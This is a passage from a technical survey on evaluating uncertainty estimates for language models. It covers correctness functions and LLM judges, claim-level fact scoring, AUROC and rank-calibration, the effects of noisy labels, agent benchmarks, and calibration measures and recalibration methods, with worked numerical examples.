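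Even so, about a quarter of the judge's rejections were mistaken. Ielanskyi and colleagues add that the verdict can change if the evaluator reruns the judge, rewords the prompt or switches to another model family. They recommend averaging results over several judges and prompts. Santilli and colleagues advise checking a judge against human raters before using it on a new task.

Human raters are the usual standard for judging the other methods, but they also make mistakes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined two collections of summaries that people had labelled for whether the source document supported them. Two adjudicators reviewed every case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the human label. When a model gave reasons and pointed to the relevant passage, the adjudicators often sided with it against the original annotators. This suggests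 that one round of human labelling is not enough for such tasks, but the models' explanations could also have swayed the adjudicators, who agreed with each other in only 83% to 87% of cases.

For some tasks, a computer can check the output without a judge or a threshold. It can run a program against a set of tests, check the solution to an equation, or confirm that a text follows a formal rule. Ielanskyi and colleagues call this exact correctness and recommend including such tasks when evaluating uncertainty scores. These checks are repeatable, but tests can miss errors on inputs they don't include. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, and it starts from zero and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number. It passes every test on lists of positive numbers, but returns zero instead of −1 for a list containing only −3 and −1.

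### Answers without a single verdict

All of these methods work best when a question has one correct answer. The correct answer to the Apollo question depends on the time zone, because it was already the morning of 21 July in Sydney when the module landed. An evaluator whose only reference is "20 July 1969" would still mark "21 July 1969" wrong. Listing several acceptable answers helps, provided the list is complete.

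An answer can also be partly right. If a model names the two moons of Mars as Phobos and Europa, an all-or-nothing loss function gives the answer a loss of 1, while one that marks each name separately gives it 0.5. Both are reasonable, but the expected loss is a probability of error only under the first.

Translations and summaries usually vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, so an error rate for them means little unless the evaluator also states the quality threshold below which an output counts as an error. Suppose one system always produces translations with a quality of 0.8 out of 1, while another produces perfect translations 80% of the time and worthless ones 20% of the time. Both have an expected loss of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the first system has an error rate of 0% and the second 20%. With a threshold of 0.9, the first system's error rate rises to 100%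 and the second's stays at 20%.

Other questions rest on a false premise, such as "In what year did Apollo 11 land on Mars?" The right response is to reject the premise, so no year can serve as the reference answer. Treating refusals as errors, as *The Illusion of Progress* did, is sensible when every question has an answer, but here it would penalise a model for declining to name a year.

### Splitting a long text into claims

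A generated biography can be right about someone's birthplace and wrong about their prizes, and a single sentence can be mixed in the same way. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in biographies by the version of ChatGPT available at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences combined supported and unsupported pieces. They therefore scored each piece separately.

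1. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Check each statement against a chosen source, which was Wikipedia in their experiments.
3. Divide the number of statements that the source supports by the total number of statements.

Human annotators first did this for biographies of 183 people, revising lists of statements that a language model had drafted. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the statements, depending on which system had written the text. The work cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version, which estimated a model's overall score with an error of less than 2%. The overall score can be accurate even when verdicts on individual claims are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

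The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The last assumption is often unrealistic. In a medical summary, a wrong dose would count the same as a wrong publication date. The score also ignores omissions, so a biography consisting of one true sentence would get 100%.

A low error rate per claim can still leave a long text unreliable. If each claim has a 5% risk of being false and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 claims is

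1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

or 64%. Bringing this down to 5% would require a risk of about 0.26% per claim.

Errors within a text are not independent. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that a false claim near the start of a text can lead the model to make more. Min and colleagues found that the later parts of biographies were less accurate, perhaps partly for this reason and partly because the early parts cover better-known facts, such as nationality and profession. For a given error rate per claim, more texts are free of errors when the errors cluster in a few texts. Suppose each text contains 20 claims and 5% of all claims are false. The chance that a text contains an error is only 5% if the claims in each text are either all true or all false, but it is 100% if every text contains exactly one false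 claim.

Uncertainty scores also need adapting to claims. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues point out that comparing whole sampled texts doesn't work, because another sample may never mention the claim in question. They describe three alternatives:

- Multiply the probabilities of only those tokens that belong to the claim.
- Ask the model about each claim separately, as P(True) does for whole answers.
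- Replace individual tokens in the claim with the model's other likely choices and check whether the meaning changes. This is called claim-conditioned probability.

Token probabilities depend on the preceding text, so a false claim that follows naturally from an earlier one may appear almost certain. If claim-level scores are good enough, a system can delete the doubtful claims and keep the rest. Some methods for doing this guarantee a limit on the remaining errors.

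### True, supported and answerable

FActScore measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. For example, if a company gives a model a memo saying its office opened in 2015, when it actually opened in 2014, the model's claim that it opened in 2015 would be supported by the memo but false.

| Question | Answer | True? | Does the memo support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the office open? | 2015 | No | Yes |
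| When did the office open? | 2014 | Yes | No |
| Who designed the office? | Any name | Possibly | No, the memo doesn't mention a designer |

"2014" is an error if the task is to summarise the memo, but "2015" is an error if the user wants to know when the office opened. The question about the designer has an answer, but not in the memo, so it is unanswerable for a system that may use only the memo.

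Min and colleagues defined their score by whether a source supports each claim, because users trust different sources. They also examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported in text from Perplexity, an AI search service. In seven cases, the annotators had found no mention of something that Wikipedia would be expected to include, such as an actor's donations to charity, but the claim could still be true. Three others were annotation errors, typically because the information was on a different page, and one claim repeated a mistake in Wikipedia. Counting every unsupported claim as false would therefore overstate the number of false claims.

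Liang and colleagues also distinguish an answer that the document supports from an answer that the model took from the document. A model could produce "2015" from memory without using the memo. Readers can't tell this from the text alone, yet most methods for detecting whether a model relied on a document have been tested only against labels of whether the document supports the answer.

Their survey, published in November 2026, found that few papers test uncertainty scores against anything other than correctness. Of the 159 papers they examined, 146 tested scores against correctness, 11 against whether the text was supported by or relied on a document, and 3 against properties of the question, such as whether it has an answer. (Some papers tested more than one.) Of the 146 papers on correctness, 81 reported only ranking measures such as AUROC, which can show that higher scores go with more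 errors but not that a score equals an error frequency.

### Whether uncertainty is spread or risk

Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictive state, which can be its internal activations, token probabilities or the meanings of its possible answers. On this view, uncertainty has no ground truth, so an evaluator can only test how well a score serves as a proxy for something that does, such as correctness. Ielanskyi and colleagues, by contrast, expect a score to help estimate risk.

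The model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 as the capital of Australia has a low uncertainty score. If uncertainty means the spread of the model's answers, that score is accurate because the answers vary very little, and the mistake is to take it as evidence that the answer is right. If uncertainty means the risk of error, the score is a bad estimate. Similarly, the high score of the model that knows 20 desert animals is an accurate measure of spread but a bad estimate of risk.

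One advantage of treating uncertainty as spread is that it doesn't change when an evaluator replaces ROUGE with a judge. The loss can change even when the model doesn't, as with the long Apollo answer, which has a loss of 1 under ROUGE-L F1 and 0 under a competent judge. But someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know the risk of error, and spread helps them only if evidence links it to the kind of errors they care about.

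### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, even the question may be unsettled. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing uncertainty measures neglect what the user has left out, which can be the task itself or some detail needed to carry it out. If someone pastes in an email without instructions, they might want a summary or a reply:

probability of a response = sum over tasks of (probability that the user wants the task × probability of the response for that task)

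A model that would perform either task perfectly still has a wide spread of responses, because the prompt doesn't specify which task the user wants. This information has to come from the user rather than from more training data.

Ordinary questions often leave out details that affect the answer. The answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, are ambiguous. Suppose half the people who ask about the film mean one country and half mean another, where it came out on a different date. Whichever date the model gives, the risk of error is 0.5. If the model first asks which country the user means, the risk can fall to zero, because the user's reply adds the missing detail to the input x.

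Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the release date can't be cleanly classed as aleatoric or epistemic, because it is irreducible given the conversation so far but reducible if the model can ask another question. They would also like models to explain in words which answers are possible and what information would decide between them, though they acknowledge that a number is better when another program has to decide whether to accept an answer.

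A correctness function built for single answers has no good way to score a clarifying question. It may count the question as a refusal, and therefore an error, even when asking was the best response. But giving credit for every question would reward a model that keeps asking questions instead of answering.

For agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps, evaluators must also choose whether to mark each turn or only the final result. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh et al., 2026) surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four judge every turn. Most give a single verdict at the end. The two kinds of verdict can differ considerably. An agent that looks up the wrong order, then notices and finds the right one, has made an error but completed the task. An agent that cancels the wrong booking may be unable to recover, even if it makes no further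 errors.

Oh and colleagues also tested whether familiar scores predict failure at the level of the whole task. They ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated customer-service tasks and averaged each score over all of the agent's turns. These are the resulting AUROCs:

| Agent and type of task | Tasks completed | NLL | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
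| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Several of these figures are close to 0.5, the value expected by chance. Those in the last row are imprecise because they are based on very few failures. Averaging may be part of the problem, since one disastrous step has little effect on the mean of a long series. Agents also often have several good options, such as checking a customer's booking first or asking about dates first. Because so few benchmarks judge individual turns, researchers can seldom tell whether an agent is spreading probability over good options like these or is really unsure what to do.

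## Whether higher scores go with more errors, and how faulty labels distort the answer

Most of the comparisons so far rely on AUROC, which tests only whether answers with higher uncertainty scores are wrong more often. To calculate it, the answers are sorted by score and each is labeled correct or incorrect. A correctness function assigns these labels, and its mistakes can change the result a great deal.

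### AUROC for ten answers

Suppose a model has answered ten questions, and the answers run from the least uncertain at place 1 to the most uncertain at place 10:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs with one of each. The wrong answers at places 8, 9 and 10 each have a higher score than all six right answers. The wrong answer at place 4 has a higher score than only three of them, those at places 1, 2 and 3. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score:

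AUROC = (3 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 24 = 21/24 = 0.875

A tied pair would count as half.

Lists with errors in different places can have the same AUROC. If the errors were at places 6, 7, 8 and 10, the sum would be 5 + 5 + 5 + 6, which is again 21. But the five least uncertain answers would then all be right, whereas one of the five is wrong in the original list, so someone who planned to keep only that half would prefer the second list. The prediction rejection ratio tracks accuracy as the most uncertain answers are dropped. Averaged over the ten possible cut-offs, it is 0.79 for the original list and 0.85 for the second, because the original list's error among the five least uncertain answers remains at most cut-offs.

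### Rank-calibration for graded answers

AUROC requires every answer to be labeled right or wrong. Translations and summaries usually get a grade on a scale, so an evaluator has to choose the threshold above which an output counts as right, and this choice can decide which uncertainty score looks best. Huang and colleagues compared several scores on GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions, grading the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the answer did worse than the other scores with thresholds below 0.2 but best with thresholds above 0.8.

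They propose a test without a threshold. Let reg(u) be the average quality of answers whose uncertainty score is u. A score U is rank-calibrated if quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises, so that an answer's rank by uncertainty matches its rank by expected quality:

P(U ≤ u) = P(reg(U) ≥ reg(u)) for every u

The rank-calibration error is the average gap between the two sides. To estimate it, Huang and colleagues sort the answers by score, divide them into groups of equal size, and compare the groups' ranks. Here is an example with five groups:

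| Group, from least to most uncertain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share of other groups with lower uncertainty | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Share of other groups with higher quality | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The error is the average gap, 0.10. If the score were unrelated to quality, the groups would be in random order and the error would be about 0.33.

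Huang and colleagues report these errors, among others, for a Llama 2 chat model, again using ROUGE-L to grade the answers. Eccentricity is another score based on the network of similarities between sampled answers.

| Questions | NLL | Semantic entropy | Degree | EigV | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.204 |
| Google searches (Natural Questions) | 0.211 | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.227 |
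| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.053 | 0.210 | 0.179 | 0.137 | 0.304 |

NLL has the lowest error on two of the three datasets and nearly the highest on the third. On SQuAD, Eccentricity's ranking is close to random.

Rank-calibration checks the direction of the relationship but not its strength. If the five groups had average qualities of 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, the rank-calibration error would be zero, although the uncertainty score would hardly help anyone find the bad answers. Faults in the grades also affect the result. Even without a threshold, ROUGE-L can give a long, correct answer a low grade.

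### Random mistakes in the verdicts

The simplest fault is a correctness function that gives the wrong verdict with probability p, whatever the answer and its score. Ielanskyi and colleagues work out the effect on AUROC. Write A for the AUROC with perfect verdicts, and suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common. Now pick one answer that the function marked wrong and one that it marked right:

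| Verdicts on the pair | Probability | Chance that the answer marked wrong has the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | (1 − p)² | A |
| One mistaken | 2p(1 − p) | 0.5 |
| Both mistaken | p² | 1 − A |

In the middle row, the two answers are really both right or both wrong, so either is equally likely to have the higher score. Multiplying across and adding up gives

observed AUROC = (1 − p)²A + p(1 − p) + p²(1 − A) = A(1 − 2p) + p

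If A is 0.80 and one verdict in ten is mistaken, the observed AUROC is 0.74.

The formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. Suppose instead that 800 of 1,000 answers are right. With the same 10% of mistakes, the function marks 180 wrong answers and 80 right ones as wrong, so only 69% of its "errors" are real. It marks 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones as right, so 97% of those verdicts are correct. A more general formula, which follows from the appendix of Santilli and colleagues, covers this case:

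observed AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (0.692 + 0.973 − 1) = 0.70

If 95% of the answers are right, the same calculation gives 0.59, so a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 would look only a little better than chance. Label mistakes therefore matter more as models improve, because there are fewer real errors and more right answers that the function can wrongly reject. In the experiments of Ielanskyi and colleagues, most of the instruction-tuned models answered between 92% and 96% of the SQuAD questions correctly.

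Ielanskyi and colleagues call this effect a bias. Santilli and colleagues write in their main text that random mistakes leave AUROC noisy but unbiased, although their appendix shows the pull towards 0.5. They are correct that the effect doesn't favour any particular score. In a large enough test, the better of two scores still gets the higher AUROC, as long as the verdicts are better than chance, but the gap between them shrinks. In the example with 95% right answers, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 would appear only 0.016 apart, a difference that a small test could easily miss.

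### When the score and the verdict share a bias

Labelling mistakes do more harm if they depend on something that also affects the score. Many scores rise with the length of an answer, and many correctness functions are more likely to reject long answers. In the ten-answer list, suppose the function rejects the right answer at place 7 because it is long and accepts the wrong answer at place 4 because it is short. The answers labelled as errors are now at places 7 to 10, and the AUROC rises from 0.875 to 1. If the function's two mistakes had instead been to reject the right answer at place 1 and accept the wrong one at place 10, the AUROC would have fallen to 12/24, or 0.5.

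Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They compared eight uncertainty scores under seven correctness functions, using four sets of questions and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence, so answers could differ in length. Changing only the correctness function changed how the uncertainty scores ranked.

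The clearest evidence comes from using answer length alone as an uncertainty score. Length did about as well as serious methods when answers were labeled using word-overlap or embedding measures, but it came last when they were labeled using an LLM judge or AlignScore. If length really predicted errors in these datasets, it should have done as well with the labels that agree best with human judgments. The 450 human-rated answers support this reading, since ROUGE-L scores were higher for short answers even among those that all four raters considered right. However, these ratings cover only one of the four models, and the raters judged whether an answer matched the reference, not whether it was true.

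Length is probably not the only source of bias shared by uncertainty scores and correctness labels. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce its answer's overlap with the reference answer. Writing style might affect both a model's stated confidence and a judge's verdict. If the same language model computes the score and judges the answers, its misconceptions can affect both. Evaluators can measure length easily, but they may not think to check for the other biases.

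### Choosing a favourable correctness function

Researchers can make a preferred score look better by choosing a correctness function that favors it. To measure this effect, Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the correctness function and settings that gave each score its best results, then counted how often the score ranked among the top three. They compared this with how often it ranked in the top three when they averaged results over several LLM judges.

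| Score | Average over judges | Most favourable choice |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.000 | 0.188 |

G-NLL, the score based on a single greedily decoded answer, gains nearly as much as any other score. Three of the paper's four authors had earlier proposed G-NLL, so they were exposing a weakness in the evidence for their own method. The table shows that a reasonable change in how the evaluator marks the answers can erase a lead on a question-answering benchmark. It doesn't show that anyone has chosen a correctness function dishonestly.

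Some of the disagreement arises because a widely used implementation of ROUGE-2 and BLEU returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. Most reference answers in these collections have one or two words, so a model that gives exactly the right word can get a grade of zero.

Reference answers can be faulty too. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined the 15 trivia questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in the majority. For a question about what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, the reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged version of "wild cat". Another question is about who became Prime Minister of Canada in November "last year", with no indication of when it was written.

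### One judge or several

Relying on a single LLM judge also adds noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues spent around $40 collecting up to 14 verdicts on each answer from Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models, with two prompts and different sampling temperatures. The AUROCs computed from each set of verdicts had a standard deviation as high as 0.04, so a result from one judge could be off by about 0.08 in either direction, which is larger than many published differences between uncertainty scores. Averaging the AUROCs of four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges reduced it little further.

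The halving is expected, because the judges were drawn at random from a pool and the average of four random draws always has half the standard deviation of one. The figure doesn't reflect mistakes that every judge in the pool makes. Some of the models under test came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the pool also included models related to them.

Averaging AUROCs also doesn't remove the bias caused by judges' random mistakes. If each judge makes random mistakes on 10% of the answers, and right and wrong answers are equally common, the noise formula gives an average AUROC of 0.74 when the true value is 0.80, however many judges are included. Taking a majority vote before computing the AUROC would reduce this bias. With three judges whose mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. The gain would be smaller with real judges,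 because they often make the same mistakes.

The two papers' recommendations on judges are compatible because they address different faults. Santilli and colleagues recommend an LLM judge over word overlap where possible, and they advise a check against human raters, which can reveal a systematic bias such as a preference for short answers. They used one judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, and one prompt, so their results give little indication of how much the verdicts would vary with another. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend several judges and prompts, which reduces that variation, and cite an argument that even high agreement with people may not remove a judge's biases. An evaluator could reasonably do both, though neither step repairs a faulty reference answer such as "(Wild) at". Disagreement between judges does help the evaluator find and remove such questions.

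Findings on AlignScore conflict. Santilli and colleagues found that it was among the most accurate correctness functions when compared with the human ratings they collected. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it always ranked the uncertainty scores differently from every other function they tried, but they used the small version with its default settings and think adjusting it might help.

### Tests that avoid judges

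Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend tasks whose outputs can be checked exactly. They used BigCodeBench, where a Python program must pass every unit test, and COLLIE, where a text must satisfy formal constraints. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) applies the same idea to function calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software, by comparing each call with a known correct one.

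COLLIE also shows that a judge may be useless for one task even if it agrees well with people on trivia. Each COLLIE task comes with one reference text, but a completely different text can satisfy the same constraints. The judge is usually prompted to decide whether an answer means the same as the reference, which doesn't establish whether the answer meets the constraints. Only the largest judges, when the prompt presented the reference as an example, gave labels that ranked the uncertainty scores in an order similar to the exact result.

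Two further tests use a property of the input instead of an error label, as in the work on image classifiers. To test scores on unfamiliar inputs, Ielanskyi and colleagues mixed ordinary questions with questions that have no known answer or whose answer isn't in the accompanying passage. A good score should be higher on the unanswerable questions. To test scores on corrupted inputs, they shuffled some of the words in a passage and checked whether the score rose with the share of words out of place.

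These tests don't require anyone to judge whether the answers are correct, but they measure risk only if the altered inputs lead to more errors. A model can often still find a name in a shuffled passage. It may also recognise that a question is unanswerable and confidently say so, which is the right response, yet the test penalises the method for a low uncertainty score. The results on corrupted inputs differed from the rest in that dividing the score by answer length helped, and length alone was a strong predictor.

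Ielanskyi and colleagues summarised all these experiments with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each combination of a model and a dataset is a game between two scores, and the score with the better result wins. Every score starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses points over 100,000 randomly drawn games. A score with a 400-point lead has odds of about ten to one of doing better than its opponent on a given combination. The ratings allow comparisons between scores tested on only partly overlapping tasks, but a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1.

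No score rated highest on every kind of task. G-NLL and EigenScore, which measures the spread of the model's internal activations over several sampled answers, both did well on programs. P(True) didn't stand out on any task. Simple scores were often competitive, especially outside question answering. Ielanskyi and colleagues also conclude that normalising by length does harm in nearly every setting except corrupted inputs. This seems to conflict with their own results on question answering, where length-normalised semantic entropy reached the top three far more often than the unnormalised version.

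### Results across tasks and output lengths

The LM-Polygraph benchmark shows in more detail how results vary. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on seven collections of questions, mathematics problems, translations and summaries, using Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. They mainly used the prediction rejection ratio, which works with graded quality, and AlignScore supplied the grades. The NLL column below uses the probability of the whole answer, which ranks answers in the same order as NLL.

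| Length of output, in characters | NLL | Semantic entropy | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

NLL is the best score for the shortest outputs but far from the best for long ones. This makes sense because a long answer has many alternative wordings that lower its probability, while a one-letter answer has none. But the shortest outputs are largely answers to multiple-choice questions, and the longest include solutions, translations and summaries, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of length from that of the task.

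The ranking of uncertainty scores also depends on which measure grades the text. On translations, the similarity scores that use an inference model clearly performed best when AlignScore supplied the grades, but no score clearly led under COMET, a measure designed for translation quality. AlignScore's training included natural language inference, the task that the inference model performs, so the two may share a bias. AlignScore may instead detect changes of meaning that COMET misses. On summaries, one score was far ahead of the others when ROUGE-L supplied the grades but lost that lead under AlignScore.

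Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues used AUROC to evaluate uncertainty scores for individual claims in biographies. Claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether swapping in other likely words changes a claim's meaning, reached 0.74 on Mistral's English biographies, compared with 0.65 for the probability of the claim's tokens. It reached only 0.61 on Chinese biographies from another model. GPT-4 labeled the claims, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of the English claims but only 89% of the Chinese ones. Some of the apparent drop could come from worse labels.

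The degree and EigV scores did best overall in the 2026 comparison by Ou and colleagues, but this result also needs careful interpretation. For answers without written reasoning, the ranking averages seven measures, including calibration errors, so a method can rank first without having the best AUROC. On trivia questions with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.757 for degree. On programming problems with the 1.7-billion-parameter version, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.546 for degree. That test has only 164 problems, and the reported margin on each figure is about 0.04.

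The best uncertainty score can depend on the mix of questions, even for a single model. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Why Don't You Know?* reports that semantic density, which measures how much of the model's probability lies near an answer in meaning, had the highest AUROC on questions with one correct answer, at 0.872. When the test included questions with several valid answers, predictive entropy was best, at 0.814. When ambiguous questions were added to that mix, EigV was best, at 0.788. A published ranking may therefore not hold for a developer whose questions or correctness function differ from those behind the ranking.

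## Turning scores into probabilities of error

Even if an uncertainty score ranks answers perfectly, a user may not be able to tell whether a particular answer has a 5% or a 50% chance of being wrong. To estimate that probability, one has to collect answers that have been checked for correctness and count how often those with a given score are wrong.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

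P(the prediction is right, given a confidence of p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

No finite test can check this at every value of p. Evaluators therefore sort answers into bins, such as all confidences between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a handful of answers.

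Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin m / all answers) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0 |

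The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.20, and it suits uses where one badly miscalibrated range could do serious harm.

The choice of bins affects the ECE. If half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.89, and the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.81, the bin's gap is zero even though every confidence is off by 0.08. Bins with few answers can show a gap even when the model is perfectly calibrated. For such a model, a bin of ten answers at a confidence of 0.7 would have an average gap of about 0.11 through chance alone, and a bin of 100 would have one of about 0.04. An ECE from a small test is therefore likely to be too high.

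### Why zero calibration error can be worthless

The model in the example is right 65% of the time overall. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the confidences to find the wrong answers.

The Brier score can detect this. For confidences, it is the average of (q − c)², where q is the confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three terms:

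Brier score = calibration term − resolution + a(1 − a)

- The calibration term is the average squared gap between a bin's confidence and its accuracy.
- Resolution is the average squared difference between a bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, a.
- The remaining term, a(1 − a), depends only on how often the model is right. In the example it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

Both averages weight bins by their number of answers. Here are the results for several ways of giving confidence to the same 100 answers:

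| Confidences | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as the model gave them | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.0025 | 0.2450 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 0.7 and 0.6, the accuracy of each group | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2250 |
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0 |

The last three rows all have an ECE of zero, although one is useless and another is perfect. The constant confidence even has a better Brier score than the model's own confidences, because their overconfidence worsens the score more than the little information they carry improves it.

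Correcting the confidences to 0.7 and 0.6 reduces the calibration term to zero, but resolution stays at 0.0025, far below the possible 0.2275, and the AUROC stays at about 0.55. Recalibration can make a weak score's confidences match the observed accuracy, but separating more of the right answers from the wrong ones requires a better score.

### Four ways to recalibrate

The standard methods all leave the model unchanged. They fit a function that converts an old confidence into a new one, using the confidences and verdicts for answers that the developer held out from training. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out answers come from the same distribution as later answers.

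Two of the methods use the logit of the confidence q, z = ln(q / (1 − q)), which is 2.20 for a confidence of 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6.

| Method | What it fits | New confidences in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | The accuracy in each bin | 0.70 and 0.60 | Gives every answer in a bin the same confidence |
| Isotonic regression | The non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error | 0.70 and 0.60 | Can fit noise when there are few answers |
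| Platt scaling | a and b in 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)) | 0.70 and 0.60 | Assumes a particular S-shaped curve |
| Temperature scaling | One number, T, that divides z | 0.71 and 0.54 | Adjusts every confidence by the same rule |

Histogram binning is the simplest calibration method, but it requires enough answers in every bin and loses any ordering within a bin. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function to the data, with the constraint that the function cannot decrease as the original confidence rises. If equal numbers of answers with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 had accuracies of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.70, it would merge the last two groups and give both a confidence of 0.725. The merger ties answers that the original score ranked differently.

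Platt scaling finds a and b by minimising log loss. In the example, a = 0.25 and b = 0.31 reproduce both accuracies exactly. An exact fit is easy with two parameters and two groups, but a third group might not lie on the same curve.

Temperature scaling has no b, and a is 1/T. In a classifier with several labels, it divides all the raw scores by T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together but never changes which label has the highest one, so accuracy stays the same. To move the overconfident group from 0.9 to 0.7, T must be

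T = ln(0.9 / 0.1) / ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 2.197 / 0.847 = 2.59

The same temperature moves the other group from 0.60, which was correct, to 0.54. The ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.03 but can't reach zero, because a single temperature can't make the large correction one group needs and leave the other unchanged. Minimising log loss over all 100 answers gives a compromise of T = 2.44, which produces the figures in the table.

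The fitted temperature is also imprecise. With 50 answers, an observed accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The right temperature for the overconfident group would be 4.1 if the true accuracy were 63%, and 1.8 if it were 77%.

Temperature scaling can't fully correct every calibration error. With three labels, the largest probability can't fall below one third. In the earlier three-class example, the model gave its chosen label a probability of 0.7 but was right only 30% of the time, so even an infinite temperature would leave it slightly overconfident.

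### What Guo and colleagues found in 2017

Researchers in 2005 had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two classes. Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were more accurate but much less well calibrated. These are some of their ECEs in percent, calculated with 15 bins:

| Data and network | Before | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
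|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5-layer LeNet | 4.85 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 2.02 | 13.24 |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 | 25.49 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 1.86 | No result |
| Bird species, 50-layer ResNet | 9.19 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 1.85 | 21.13 |
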